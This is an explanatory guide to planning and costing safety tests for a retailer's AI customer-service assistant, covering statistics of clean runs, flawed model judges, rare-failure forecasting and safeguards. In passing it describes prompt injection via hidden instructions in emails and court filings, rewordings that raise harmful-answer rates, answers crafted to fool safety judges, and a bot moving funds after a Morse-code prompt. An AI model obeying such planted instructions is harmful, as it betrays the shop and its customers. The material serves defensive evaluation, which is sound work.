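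The most important limit for the retailer is that Thompson sampling is designed to find failures, which is a different goal from improving decisions. It would run many tests on refunds outside policy, where failures are likely and expensive. But the owner will buy the $2,000 refund control whatever the tests find, so those failures don't affect the decision. The mismatch is worse for hidden instructions. Testing them is valuable only if a long run of clean results lets the owner drop the $10,000 control, but Thompson sampling shifts tests away from scenarios that keep passing and would probably stop well short of 40 clean trials. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn against treating a scenario as safe because the method tested it only a few times.

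The method suits the retailer better after it has made its decisions about controls, when an employee is looking for faults to fix before launch. Almost every new failure is useful at that stage.

### Finding failures or estimating how often they happen

A tester who wants to know how often an assistant fails should usually spread the trials across many scenarios. Suppose failure rates average 15% and vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Running 10 randomly chosen scenarios 10 times each estimates the average with a standard error of about 7 points. Running 100 scenarios once each takes the same number of trials and reduces the standard error to 3.6 points. Repeating a scenario gives a better measure of that scenario, but it doesn't correct for an unlucky choice of scenarios.

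Trials aimed at failures also overstate the average failure rate. In the airline replay, about 87% of the full method's first 50 trials failed, compared with 43% under uniform testing. An airline that took 87% as its failure rate would have overestimated the true rate by a factor of about two. The retailer's earlier choice about wrong policy answers depended on whether the failure rate was above 0.8%, so that test needs a representative sample of customers' questions rather than the hardest ones an employee can invent.

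Adaptive methods can also help with estimation, but they follow a different rule. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated how many prompts in a test set had a pass rate above a chosen threshold, such as 95%. They kept a beta distribution for each prompt's pass rate and always ran the prompt whose next result should most reduce the uncertainty about that number. A prompt that has failed 10 times out of 10 gets no more trials, because another failure would hardly change the count, whereas the airline method would keep running it.

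The best adaptive method tested needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than uniform testing on two sets of agent tasks: 15 simulated household chores and 27 questions that required web searches. It saved almost nothing on 100 harmful requests that a model was supposed to refuse, because the model responded to nearly all of them the same way. Adaptive selection moves runs from settled cases to doubtful ones, so it helps little when every case looks alike.

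The same idea applies to marking. A language model used as a judge may score the same answer differently each time, so testers often ask it several times and average the scores. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, assign more of a fixed number of queries to the answers whose scores vary most. On two public datasets, this reduced the largest errors compared with querying every answer equally often. The retailer could do this without special software by asking the judge twice about each conversation and asking again only where the two verdicts differ.

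### When changing tests costs money

The trials in these examples all use about the same amount of the budget, but switching to a different kind of test often uses more. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (Anwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in robotics, where a policy is the program that controls the robot. Someone has to reset the scene after every trial, and switching tasks may mean rearranging the objects or even using a different robot.

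They choose trials by expected information gain, which is the amount by which a result should reduce uncertainty about a robot's performance. To allow for cost, they divide:

Score = expected information gain / (λ × cost of switching + 1)

The number λ sets how heavily switching costs count. Suppose λ is 1, an experiment on a new task has a gain of 0.8 and a switching cost of 3, and one on the current task has a gain of 0.5. Their scores are 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 and 0.5 / 1 = 0.5, so the tester should stay with the current task.

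The method also uses similarities between tasks. A model predicts each robot program's performance from a description of the task, giving most weight to the verb, so results for picking up one object help predict performance on picking up another. Anwar and colleagues replayed existing results from real and simulated robots, with 29 to 81 tasks per dataset. Choosing trials by information gain often took less effort than choosing at random to estimate average performance, but it was only slightly better for estimating the full spread of outcomes. The method also evaluates only the next trial, so it can't account for a high-effort switch that would be worthwhile over the next 10 trials.

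For the retailer, most of the work in switching is writing new scripts and marking rules. If that takes two days for each risk category, moving between existing scripts adds little work, but opening a new category for a handful of trials is wasteful. This is another reason to test one or two categories properly.

Information gain also has a drawback, since it treats all uncertainty as equally important. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes-or-no question ranges from 0 bits when the answer is certain to 1 bit when both answers are equally likely.

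| Risk | Prior | Uncertainty | Value of removing it (EVPI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in emails | 60% | 0.97 bits | $4,000 |
| Wrong answers about policy | 30% | 0.88 bits | $5,600 |
| Refunds outside policy | 90% | 0.47 bits | $200 |

Learning the truth about refunds would provide almost half as much information as learning the truth about hidden instructions, but it would be worth only a twentieth as much money. Ranking the tests by information gain would also put hidden instructions ahead of wrong answers, even though resolving the uncertainty about wrong answers is worth more. The retailer knows what each control costs, so it can measure the value of a test in dollars. Bits are a reasonable measure for a research laboratory comparing robots, which may have no particular decision in mind.

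## What can a small number of tests reveal about rare or deliberate failures?

Suppose the retailer runs 100 test conversations and the assistant handles every one correctly. It could still be failing once in every 200 conversations, which for this retailer would mean 200 failures a year. A test with no failures only limits how common failures can be, and that limit depends on the number of conversations tested.

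### How many failures a clean test still allows

If the assistant fails in a share *q* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent trials all pass is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, testers reject any failure rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't reject is the solution to:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

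Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so *q* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

The table assumes that the trials are a random sample of all the retailer's conversations and that each trial costs $10 to write, run and mark.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate, with 95% confidence | Failures a year this still allows | Cost |
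|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 2,000 | $590 |
| 299 | 1% | 400 | $2,990 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 40 | $29,950 |

At $75 each, 400 wrongful refunds would cost $30,000, the yearly loss the owner feared from late refunds. So 299 trials without a failure can only just rule out a loss that large. Reducing the limit tenfold takes ten times as many trials, and running 2,995 would cost as much as the loss itself.

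Researchers use the same formula to plan tests. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate networks, requires a few hundred clean runs in each condition to support a claim that the chance of damage is below 1%. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses 90% confidence instead of 95%, which reduces the number of clean runs needed to show that the failure rate is below 5% from 59 to about 45.

To show a failure rate below 1%, the retailer would need 299 trials with no failures or 473 with one. It should choose the number in advance, because extending a 299-trial test to 473 after seeing one failure gives it a second chance to pass. If the true rate is exactly 1%, this raises the chance of wrongly passing from 5% to 7.6%.

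The limit is also easy to mistake for the expected failure rate, which is lower. With the prior the owner used earlier for wrong answers about policy, 299 clean trials lower the expected rate to 1/399, or about 0.25%. That is about 100 failures a year, compared with 400 at the limit. The owner should use the expected rate to decide whether to buy a control, and the limit to judge how high the failure rate could still be.

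A small sample reveals more about a risk when it includes only the conversations where that risk arises. Suppose one conversation in 20 is a request for a late refund, which makes 2,000 requests a year. If the assistant wrongly granted 400 of them, its failure rate would be 20%, and 14 trials without a wrongful refund are enough to rule that out. With 299 such trials, the limit falls to about 20 wrongful refunds a year. However, the owner has to know how common these requests are, and the test doesn't cover other conversations.

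The retailer can't afford enough tests to learn how often the rarest harms occur. The owner expects a ruinous data leak about once in ten years, or once in 400,000 conversations. Showing that leaks are no more common than that would take about 1.2 million trials without a leak, which is as many conversations as the shop has in 30 years.

### Trials that differ from real use

The formula assumes that trials are independent and resemble real conversations, and that the judge marks them correctly. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that audits don't test assumptions like these, and that changing them can substantially change a certified limit.

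Repeated runs of the same script aren't independent. If the retailer runs 30 scripts ten times each, and each script always passes or always fails, the real sample size is 30 and the limit is about 10% instead of 1%.

Small changes in wording can matter too. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested models. Rewording one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A tester who used only the original wording would probably have seen no harmful answers and judged the model safe.

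Asking each question only once also misses failures. When Angell and colleagues took only the most likely answer from Llama-3.1-8B, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The study tested small models on openly harmful requests, so its figures don't carry over to a shop. But over a shop's 40,000 conversations a year, a model also answers the same kinds of question many times.

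### Judges that miss failures

Suppose the judge misses a fifth of failures. If the assistant fails in 1.25% of conversations, the judge flags only 0.8 × 1.25% = 1% of conversations. A run of 299 clean verdicts therefore puts an upper bound of 1.25% on the true failure rate, or 500 failures a year instead of 400. The retailer would need 373 clean verdicts to lower that bound to 1%.

False alarms complicate the picture. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the general relationship:

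Share reported as failures = false-alarm rate + (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × true failure rate

If 80% of failures are reported, along with 2% of conversations without a failure, an assistant that fails 1% of the time will have 2.78% of its conversations reported, compared with 2% for an assistant that never fails. In 299 trials, that is about eight reports against six, too small a difference to tell the two assistants apart. Reading the reported conversations can rule out the false alarms, but it can't find the missed failures, because those conversations weren't reported.

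Feng and colleagues measure the judge's error rates on a small set of answers that people have marked, then adjust the pass mark to allow for uncertainty in those rates. If failures are rare, a random set will contain hardly any, so the retailer would have to write some. Suppose an employee writes 50 conversations in which the assistant clearly breaks the rules, and the judge catches 40. The true catch rate could still plausibly be 70%, which would raise the limit to 1.4%. Real failures may also be subtler than invented ones.

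Correcting for a judge's errors is more useful when failures are common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it accepts 84% of all answers, the true share of correct answers is (0.84 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 90%. In one of the paper's examples, though, it takes about 200 human-marked answers to narrow the true share to a range of ten percentage points. That range is much too wide to show that failures are below 1%.

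Model judges can do much worse than miss a fifth of failures:

- Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of the answers could raise a safety judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. If that happened to the retailer's judge, it would miss 44% of failures and the limit would be 1.8%. Answers designed to deceive the judge got every harmful response past some judges.
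- *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,442 human-verified labels on answers produced under attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.
- *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated areas such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence.

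The retailer can avoid most of this for refunds by checking them with ordinary code. To catch wrong answers about policy, somebody should read a sample of the conversations the judge passed.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen yet

Some passes are much closer to failure than others, and recording only pass or fail loses that information. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses to predict failures that a test is too small to reveal.

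To forecast rare failures, researchers can estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces the unwanted behaviour on any one attempt. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high. The points tend to lie close to a straight line, which researchers extend to forecast how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts.

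For example, suppose one in 100 of 1,000 test prompts has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. On the line through these two points, the size of the exponent falls by a quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, from 4 to 3, then to 2.25 and 1.69. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or about 2%, which is much higher than the probability for any prompt in the test.

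Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Anthropic models. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, and 34% of forecasts were too low. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, which makes large ratios easier to get, but a deployer couldn't know which forecasts to trust.

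Going from 1,000 test prompts to the retailer's 40,000 conversations is a 40-fold increase, well within this range. Measuring the elicitation probabilities is harder. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues read the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the model, which requires access to its output probabilities. Without that access, the retailer would have to run each prompt repeatedly. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew 100 answers per prompt, and 500 when fewer than ten prompts had produced any failures. At 100 answers each, 1,000 prompts would take 100,000 runs, which would cost between $620 and $360,000 at the model fees quoted earlier for customer-service conversations. If hardly any prompts ever fail, the retailer still can't fit a line to extrapolate from.

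The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same mix as the real ones. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show that its forecasts can be far too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. They also used it on real user messages marked as toxic to forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all 11 models. Their remedy is to retrain the model to make its failures easier to predict, which a business renting a model usually can't do.

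Other follow-up work reduces the number of runs but needs more access:

| Method | Gain | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | The model's weights, to create an unsafe version whose answers can be reweighted |
| Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* | Up to 30 times fewer samples | A less safe variant of the same model, and the probabilities both give to each next word |
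| Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* | Estimates from as few as 200 runs | Only prompts and answers |

A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could try either of the methods that need inside access. Eshra and colleagues' method doesn't need it, and they tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among others. If each stage of their method keeps the worst tenth of the prompts and generates variations on them, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand. But the prompts come from a mathematical procedure rather than from customers, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use. They measured excessively long and repetitive answers, so the method is more useful for comparing models' running costs than for predicting wrongful refunds.

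### Attackers don't fail at random

A failure rate measured on randomly sampled conversations can understate how often the assistant will fail against a fraudster, who will resend any email that fools it.

Suppose 1% of possible wordings for a hidden instruction work. If the retailer tests 100 wordings at random, it has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. A fraudster who tries 100 has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and nearly every attempt after that succeeds. The fraudster pays far less than $10 per trial and has no deadline.

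Brown and Cox (2011) argue more generally, in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, that the chance of an attack depends on what the attacker knows, which may be more than the defender knows. In their example, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, saving 900,000 of those lives if it is hit, or both lightly, saving 800,000 whichever is hit.

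Plan B looks better for the attacker, so a conventional analysis would put all the protection there. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. B has a 60% chance of working, and if it won't work, the attacker switches to A.

- Protecting only B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average.
- Protecting both lightly saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

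Spreading the protection is better here only because the attacker can learn enough to change which target they attack. If research could barely change the attacker's estimates, protecting B alone would still be right. The defender often doesn't know which case applies, so Brown and Cox recommend a defence that does acceptably well in every plausible case.

Attackers can also respond to the defence. If the retailer requires approval for refunds above $50, fraudsters may claim $49. The estimate that the approval step is 80% effective was based on today's pattern of refunds, which the step could change. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who deliberately avoids the attacks the defender ranks as most likely, so the ranking becomes wrong as soon as the defender acts on it.

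The argument originally concerned terrorism and used invented numbers, but it fits refund fraud at least as well, because a fraudster loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. Testing for attacks is still useful, since a successful attack proves that a weakness exists and shows how it works. If a test finds nothing, we can conclude only that this tester didn't find a way in with this much effort.

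### Safeguards that don't depend on a failure rate

When no affordable test can settle the question, the owner can limit the damage a failure would do. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) collects more than 100 strategies that work without estimates of probability, from fields such as nuclear engineering, medicine and finance, and several would suit the retailer.

Limits on the assistant's authority are the strongest safeguards, because they hold whatever it writes. If the order system lets the assistant see only the logged-in customer's orders, the assistant can't reveal anyone else's address from that system. Ordinary software enforces this rule and usually behaves the same way every time, so the owner learns more from a few attempts to break each part of it than from the same number of conversations with a language model. Checking the permissions might take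 an afternoon. The owner could make passing this check a hard gate, which means the assistant can't launch without it, whatever the other results.

Requiring a person's approval makes sense for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. For example, the assistant could prepare a large refund and let an employee release the money. Gutfraind and Bier also suggest a fail-safe design, in which the system hands over to a person when something unusual happens, such as a customer's third refund in a week.

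A safety margin makes a limit stricter than the owner's best guess requires. Suppose the shop could survive a $10,000 loss, and refunds rarely exceed $2,000 a day. The owner sets a limit of $2,500 a day, after which an employee must approve any further refunds, and someone checks the log every morning. If every refund in a day were fraudulent, the shop would lose at most $2,500. If nobody checked the log over a three-day weekend, it could lose $7,500, which it would still survive.

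A staged release starts with a small share of customers. If the assistant handles 10% of conversations for four weeks, an employee can read about 300 real conversations. If none contains a failure and these customers are typical, the upper limit on the failure rate is again about 1%, and the retailer doesn't have to judge whether a script resembles a real customer. At three minutes each, reading the conversations costs $600, compared with $2,990 for writing and running 299 trials. But any failures would affect real customers, so the other limits on the assistant should already be in place. A patient fraudster may also wait until the retailer has relaxed its checks.

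All of these measures cost money. The four-week release postpones $5,400 in savings, which is 90% of the $1,500 the assistant would save each week. Requiring approval for every refund above $50 costs $8,000 a year. The daily limit will delay legitimate refunds after Christmas, when many customers return presents.

Safeguards can also fail, and one safeguard sometimes causes another to fail. Gutfraind and Bier acknowledge that overlapping safety systems add cost and complexity and can introduce new kinds of failure, citing the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. At the retailer, a wave of fraudulent claims could hit the daily limit and leave one employee with hundreds of refunds to review, and that employee might approve them all to clear the backlog.

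The evidence for the catalogue is also limited. In an earlier project that tried to reduce false statements by an AI system, reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project. This shows that the catalogue can prompt ideas, but not that it reduces harm. Gutfraind and Bier expect estimates based on data to offer better value once enough data exist.

Even without a reliable probability, the owner can work out how likely a harm would have to be for a safeguard to be worth its price. Suppose restricting the assistant's access to orders costs $2,000 a year and would prevent the $500,000 data leak. The restriction is worth it if the chance of a leak is above $2,000 / $500,000 = 0.4% a year. The owner guessed 10%, so the restriction would still be worth the money even if that guess were 20 times too high.

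## Where can the probabilities and losses come from?

Most of the retailer's figures so far have been the owner's guesses, such as a 30% chance of a flaw or a $50,000 loss. A business without a risk department can replace some of these guesses with data and improve the rest. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, prefer direct measurement, then estimates pieced together from partial sources, then expert opinion. If the top of the experts' plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom, they recommend giving no estimate.

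### The prior

A system card, the report a developer publishes on how it tested a model, is a free place to start. But the developer tested the model without the retailer's instructions, returns page or refund tools, and may not have tested for the retailer's main worry. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that compared similar documents with recorded incidents and found that developers and researchers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation.

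Published failure rates also go out of date quickly. Mengesha and colleagues used figures that OpenAI released in October 2025 to estimate how often ChatGPT's default model gave an undesirable reply in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Their estimate was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. A prior based on the July figure would have been more than seven times too high by October.

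Public benchmarks measure how often a model fails in a situation that the tester has set up, so the owner has to multiply that failure rate by how often the situation arises. The owner can estimate this frequency from the shop's support logs. Reading 200 randomly chosen conversations from last year, at three minutes each, would cost $400. If 10 of them are requests for late refunds, the share is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 9%. Customers who get undeserved refunds have no reason to complain, so an employee has to check a sample of refunds to find the wrongful ones.

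The retailer could estimate failure rates by running a short pilot of its own assistant. For two weeks before the launch, the assistant would draft a reply to every message while employees keep answering customers themselves. Reading 100 of the roughly 1,500 drafts would cost $200, plus any cost of delaying the launch. The retailer would then have a record of near misses, meaning failures caught before they take effect, and the number of drafts checked, which is the denominator of the failure rate. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes deployers' own audit data as the most direct source of such denominators.

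But a silent pilot can't show whether the assistant would give in after a customer's third angry message, because the customer sees and reacts to only the employee's replies. The pilot is therefore better for estimating how often the assistant would give wrong answers about policy than how often it would grant late refunds.

The owner can combine a benchmark with a pilot by counting the benchmark as a few imaginary trials in a beta distribution. If the benchmark suggests a failure rate of 5%, setting *a* = 1 and *b* = 19 gives it the weight of 20 trials. If the pilot then has one failure in 100 drafts, the expected rate falls to 2 / 120, or about 1.7%.

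### Why incident counts aren't failure rates

The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from media reports, had reached entry number 1697 by late September 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries added from May to July. The two previous roundups listed 109 for February to April and 108 for November to January.

Atherton warns that clusters in the data partly reflect what the database's staff were researching at the time, so the 36% rise in entries between spring and summer does not show that AI failures rose by that much. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton searched its local news for cases that foreign media had missed. One entry on the home page in September concerned a Kansas police lieutenant whose arrest a local station had reported in 2022.

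Mengesha and colleagues explain that a count mixes three things:

Recorded incidents = number of uses × failures per use × share of failures recorded

The owner needs the number of failures per use, but an incident database supplies only a count of failures, which also depends on how much people use the system. Mengesha and colleagues show how misleading such a count can be, using conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The researchers estimate that US users had 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, assuming that OpenAI's figures also hold for other chatbots. But the number of conversations in which users sought support on these subjects rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from 60% to about 33%.

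Reporting is also selective, because news outlets prefer surprising or controversial stories. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that incident data typically reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur. This bias can change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public attention to AI increases the number of reports, while routine use makes each failure less newsworthy.

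Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. During 2024, ChatGPT's weekly users roughly doubled, from 140 million to 300 million. The comparison is loose because the database covers many other kinds of AI, but it shows that the count can rise while the failure rate falls. The count also depends on who collects it. The OECD's monitor, which groups news articles and includes hazards as well as actual harm, listed about 19,565 entries in early December 2026, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database.

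Incident databases are much better for finding failure modes than for estimating how often they occur. Entries from May to July include a Brazilian court petition with hidden instructions for an AI system, a Meta support bot that reportedly helped people take over Instagram accounts, and a trading bot that reportedly transferred $200,000 in tokens after receiving a prompt in Morse code. A shop owner could turn each of these into a test case without knowing how common it is.

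### The yearly loss

The easiest way to estimate a yearly loss is to multiply the cost of one failure by the number of failures in a year. For example, the owner's $50,000 for wrong answers about policy could come from 2,000 wrong answers a year at $25 each.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Estimate | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Honouring a mistaken promise | One in four costs $40, so $10 on average | Refund and shipping records |
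| Staff time | Six minutes at $40 an hour, so $4 | Timing a few follow-ups |
| Lost customers | One in ten leaves, taking $110 in future profit, so $11 | Repeat orders by customers who complained, compared with similar customers who didn't |

The figure for lost customers is the least certain, because people who complain may differ from those who don't. Fines are too rare and too large to average into the cost of each answer. The owner can estimate them separately by using the regulator's past decisions against similar businesses to estimate the probability and amount of a fine, then multiplying the two.

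A company's accounts leave out some of the harms it causes. Publicly traded US companies must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved. The companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information or to democracy. The study covers what companies disclosed, not what they tested, but a deployer that lists only its own losses will leave out harms to society in the same way.

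The gap can change which test the owner should choose. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the assistant wrongly refuses refunds to customers who write in broken English. If it does, 500 customers would lose $75 each every year, or $37,500 in total, while the shop would lose only $5,000 in future business and would keep the money it owed. Having an employee review refusals would prevent these losses for $6,000 a year. If the owner counts only the shop's $5,000, the review would cost more than it saves even if the problem were certain, so a test is worth nothing. If the owner counts the full $42,500, a test with 80% sensitivity is worth $3,340, more than the $3,080 for the test of wrong answers about policy.

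Counting other people's losses doesn't always favour testing. If the total were $200,000, the owner should introduce the review even after a clean result, so the test would again be worth nothing. Leaving out these losses would still be a mistake, because the shop would then go without a review it should have.

MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 types of harm, including physical, financial and psychological harm and violations of human rights, and can serve as a checklist. The scale rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harms that build up across many small incidents. The refused refunds could easily be such a harm, since no single $75 refusal looks serious.

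### The control's cost and the test's sensitivity

The cost of a control is usually the easiest input to find. Software has a price, and an employee can time 20 refund checks in about an hour. If some of the 20 refunds are legitimate, the same trial can also show how often the control would delay or refuse honest customers.

To estimate a test's sensitivity, the owner can break the assistant on purpose. An employee makes ten copies, puts a different fault in each, such as a missing rule about sale items, and runs the same test on all of them. If the test catches eight, its sensitivity is about 80%, though with only ten copies the true figure could be from 44% to 97%. The estimate may also be too high if real faults are subtler than the planted ones.

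### Asking people for numbers

Where data run out, the owner has to rely on judgement, and some ways of collecting it are better than others. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested a method whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each person first privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. Asking for all four reduces overconfidence. The group then compares answers and discusses the reasons for them, everyone privately estimates again, and an organiser averages the new estimates.

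At the retailer, three people might privately guess that the assistant would grant 5%, 10% and 40% of late refund requests. When they discuss their guesses, they might find that the person who answered 40% was counting store credit as a refund. After agreeing on a definition, they might guess again and answer 5%, 12% and 16%, which average 11%. If they had discussed the question before guessing, the others might have moved towards 40% without finding the misunderstanding.

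Hemming and colleagues asked 76 people, in eight groups, to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and turtle strandings. The group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates, and discussion improved the estimates further. Hemming and colleagues also cite research showing that years of experience and recommendations from colleagues often fail to identify the best estimators. The retailer should therefore also get an estimate from the employee who answers the messages, rather than simply adopt the owner's figure.

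The number of questions also matters. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes an expert survey that went through three designs. Asking for every variable in the risk model took too long and was too detailed for people to reason about. Asking for a single judgement of the whole scenario was also too demanding, and it hid the reasons for the rankings. Participants had no such complaints about a design in between. For the retailer, two or three questions per risk are probably enough, such as how often the situation arises, how often the assistant fails in it and how large the loss is when it fails.

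The owner can check the estimators with questions that have known answers, such as how many refunds the shop paid last March. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, report that organisers are usually advised to ask at least ten such questions, but that so few can identify only very poor estimators. If estimators are asked for ranges that contain the truth 80% of the time, someone whose ranges contain it only 60% of the time still has a 17% chance of getting eight or more right out of ten. A small shop also can't run a full-scale exercise. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, a study of an oyster parasite, used 18 experts, 15 known-answer questions and a two-day workshop.

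### How accurate are experts on AI?

In 2022, a forecasting tournament collected predictions from 169 people, some of them experts and others "superforecasters" with strong records in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 questions that had known answers by 2025. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. But individuals did no better than simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

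Experts and superforecasters both did badly on AI. For four measures of AI progress, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. The four outcomes are related, so this may be one large surprise instead of four, but a deployer's prior about what a model can do could be wrong in the same way. Experts' views can also change quickly. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median date for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" moved from 2060 to 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which also notes that rewording a question can change the answers substantially.

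*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of AI risks. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks, spreading 100 points across five levels of harm for each. For each of 18 risks, the experts estimated at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments took no new measures. Their average estimate for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%.

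Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. Many of the risks have no past cases to calibrate against, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. The ranking also depended on the question. Overreliance and unsafe use of AI ranked 20th when specialists in that risk rated its severity, but eighth when all the experts named their three greatest concerns.

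The retailer can't use these numbers as priors. Even its $500,000 data leak would fall below the severity scale's middle level, which starts at $1 million. The survey also didn't cover how well particular measures would work, and the value of a test depends on that.

### Language models as a source of failure modes

Experts are scarce and expensive, so some researchers have tried language models as substitutes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses both human experts and simulated ones to estimate the inputs of a risk model. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted to explore the idea but worried that it lacked empirical validation.

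A radiotherapy study suggests that language models are more useful for listing failures than for rating them. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) examined software that plans radiation treatment automatically. Human teams had already searched the software for failures, and one team had found 290. Staff who knew the software well then asked four language models for more. The models proposed 190 failure modes. The experts rejected 44 as irrelevant or not meaningful, removed 67 duplicates and accepted the remaining 79 as new.

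Only three of the 79 had an RPN above 125, the study's threshold for high risk, and all three concerned unclear responsibility. In the highest-rated one, with an RPN of 360, clinic staff skip their own safety checks because they assume the software has already done them. Two groups of users in South Africa agreed that this could happen but said their clinics had safeguards against it.

The models' ratings were much less useful. Their average RPN was 110, compared with the experts' 36, mostly because the models rated failures as more severe and harder to detect. The two sets of ratings also ranked the failures very differently. Their concordance was 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from random ordering, though Nair and colleagues call this modest agreement.

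The study doesn't show that language models find failures that people can't. No human team repeated the search for comparison, and the small overlap between the two antibiotic teams' lists suggests that a new team might also have found dozens of failures. The missing comparison matters less to a small shop without a second team. Reviewing 190 suggestions at two minutes each would cost the retailer about $250.

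### Are invented probabilities any better than invented ratings?

At first, a 30% prior is often as made up as a severity rating of 7, but the owner can later check an estimated failure rate against the shop's records.

This works less well for the prior on a flaw. The assistant either has the flaw or doesn't, and neither outcome proves that 30% was wrong. The owner would need to compare many such priors with what testing found, and a shop with six risk categories will take years to collect enough.

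A rough prior may be good enough for the decision. The $1,000 test for wrong answers about policy is worth its cost at any prior between about 3% and 43%, so the owner doesn't need to decide whether it is 20% or 30%. Varying the other inputs in the same way shows which guesses need more work.

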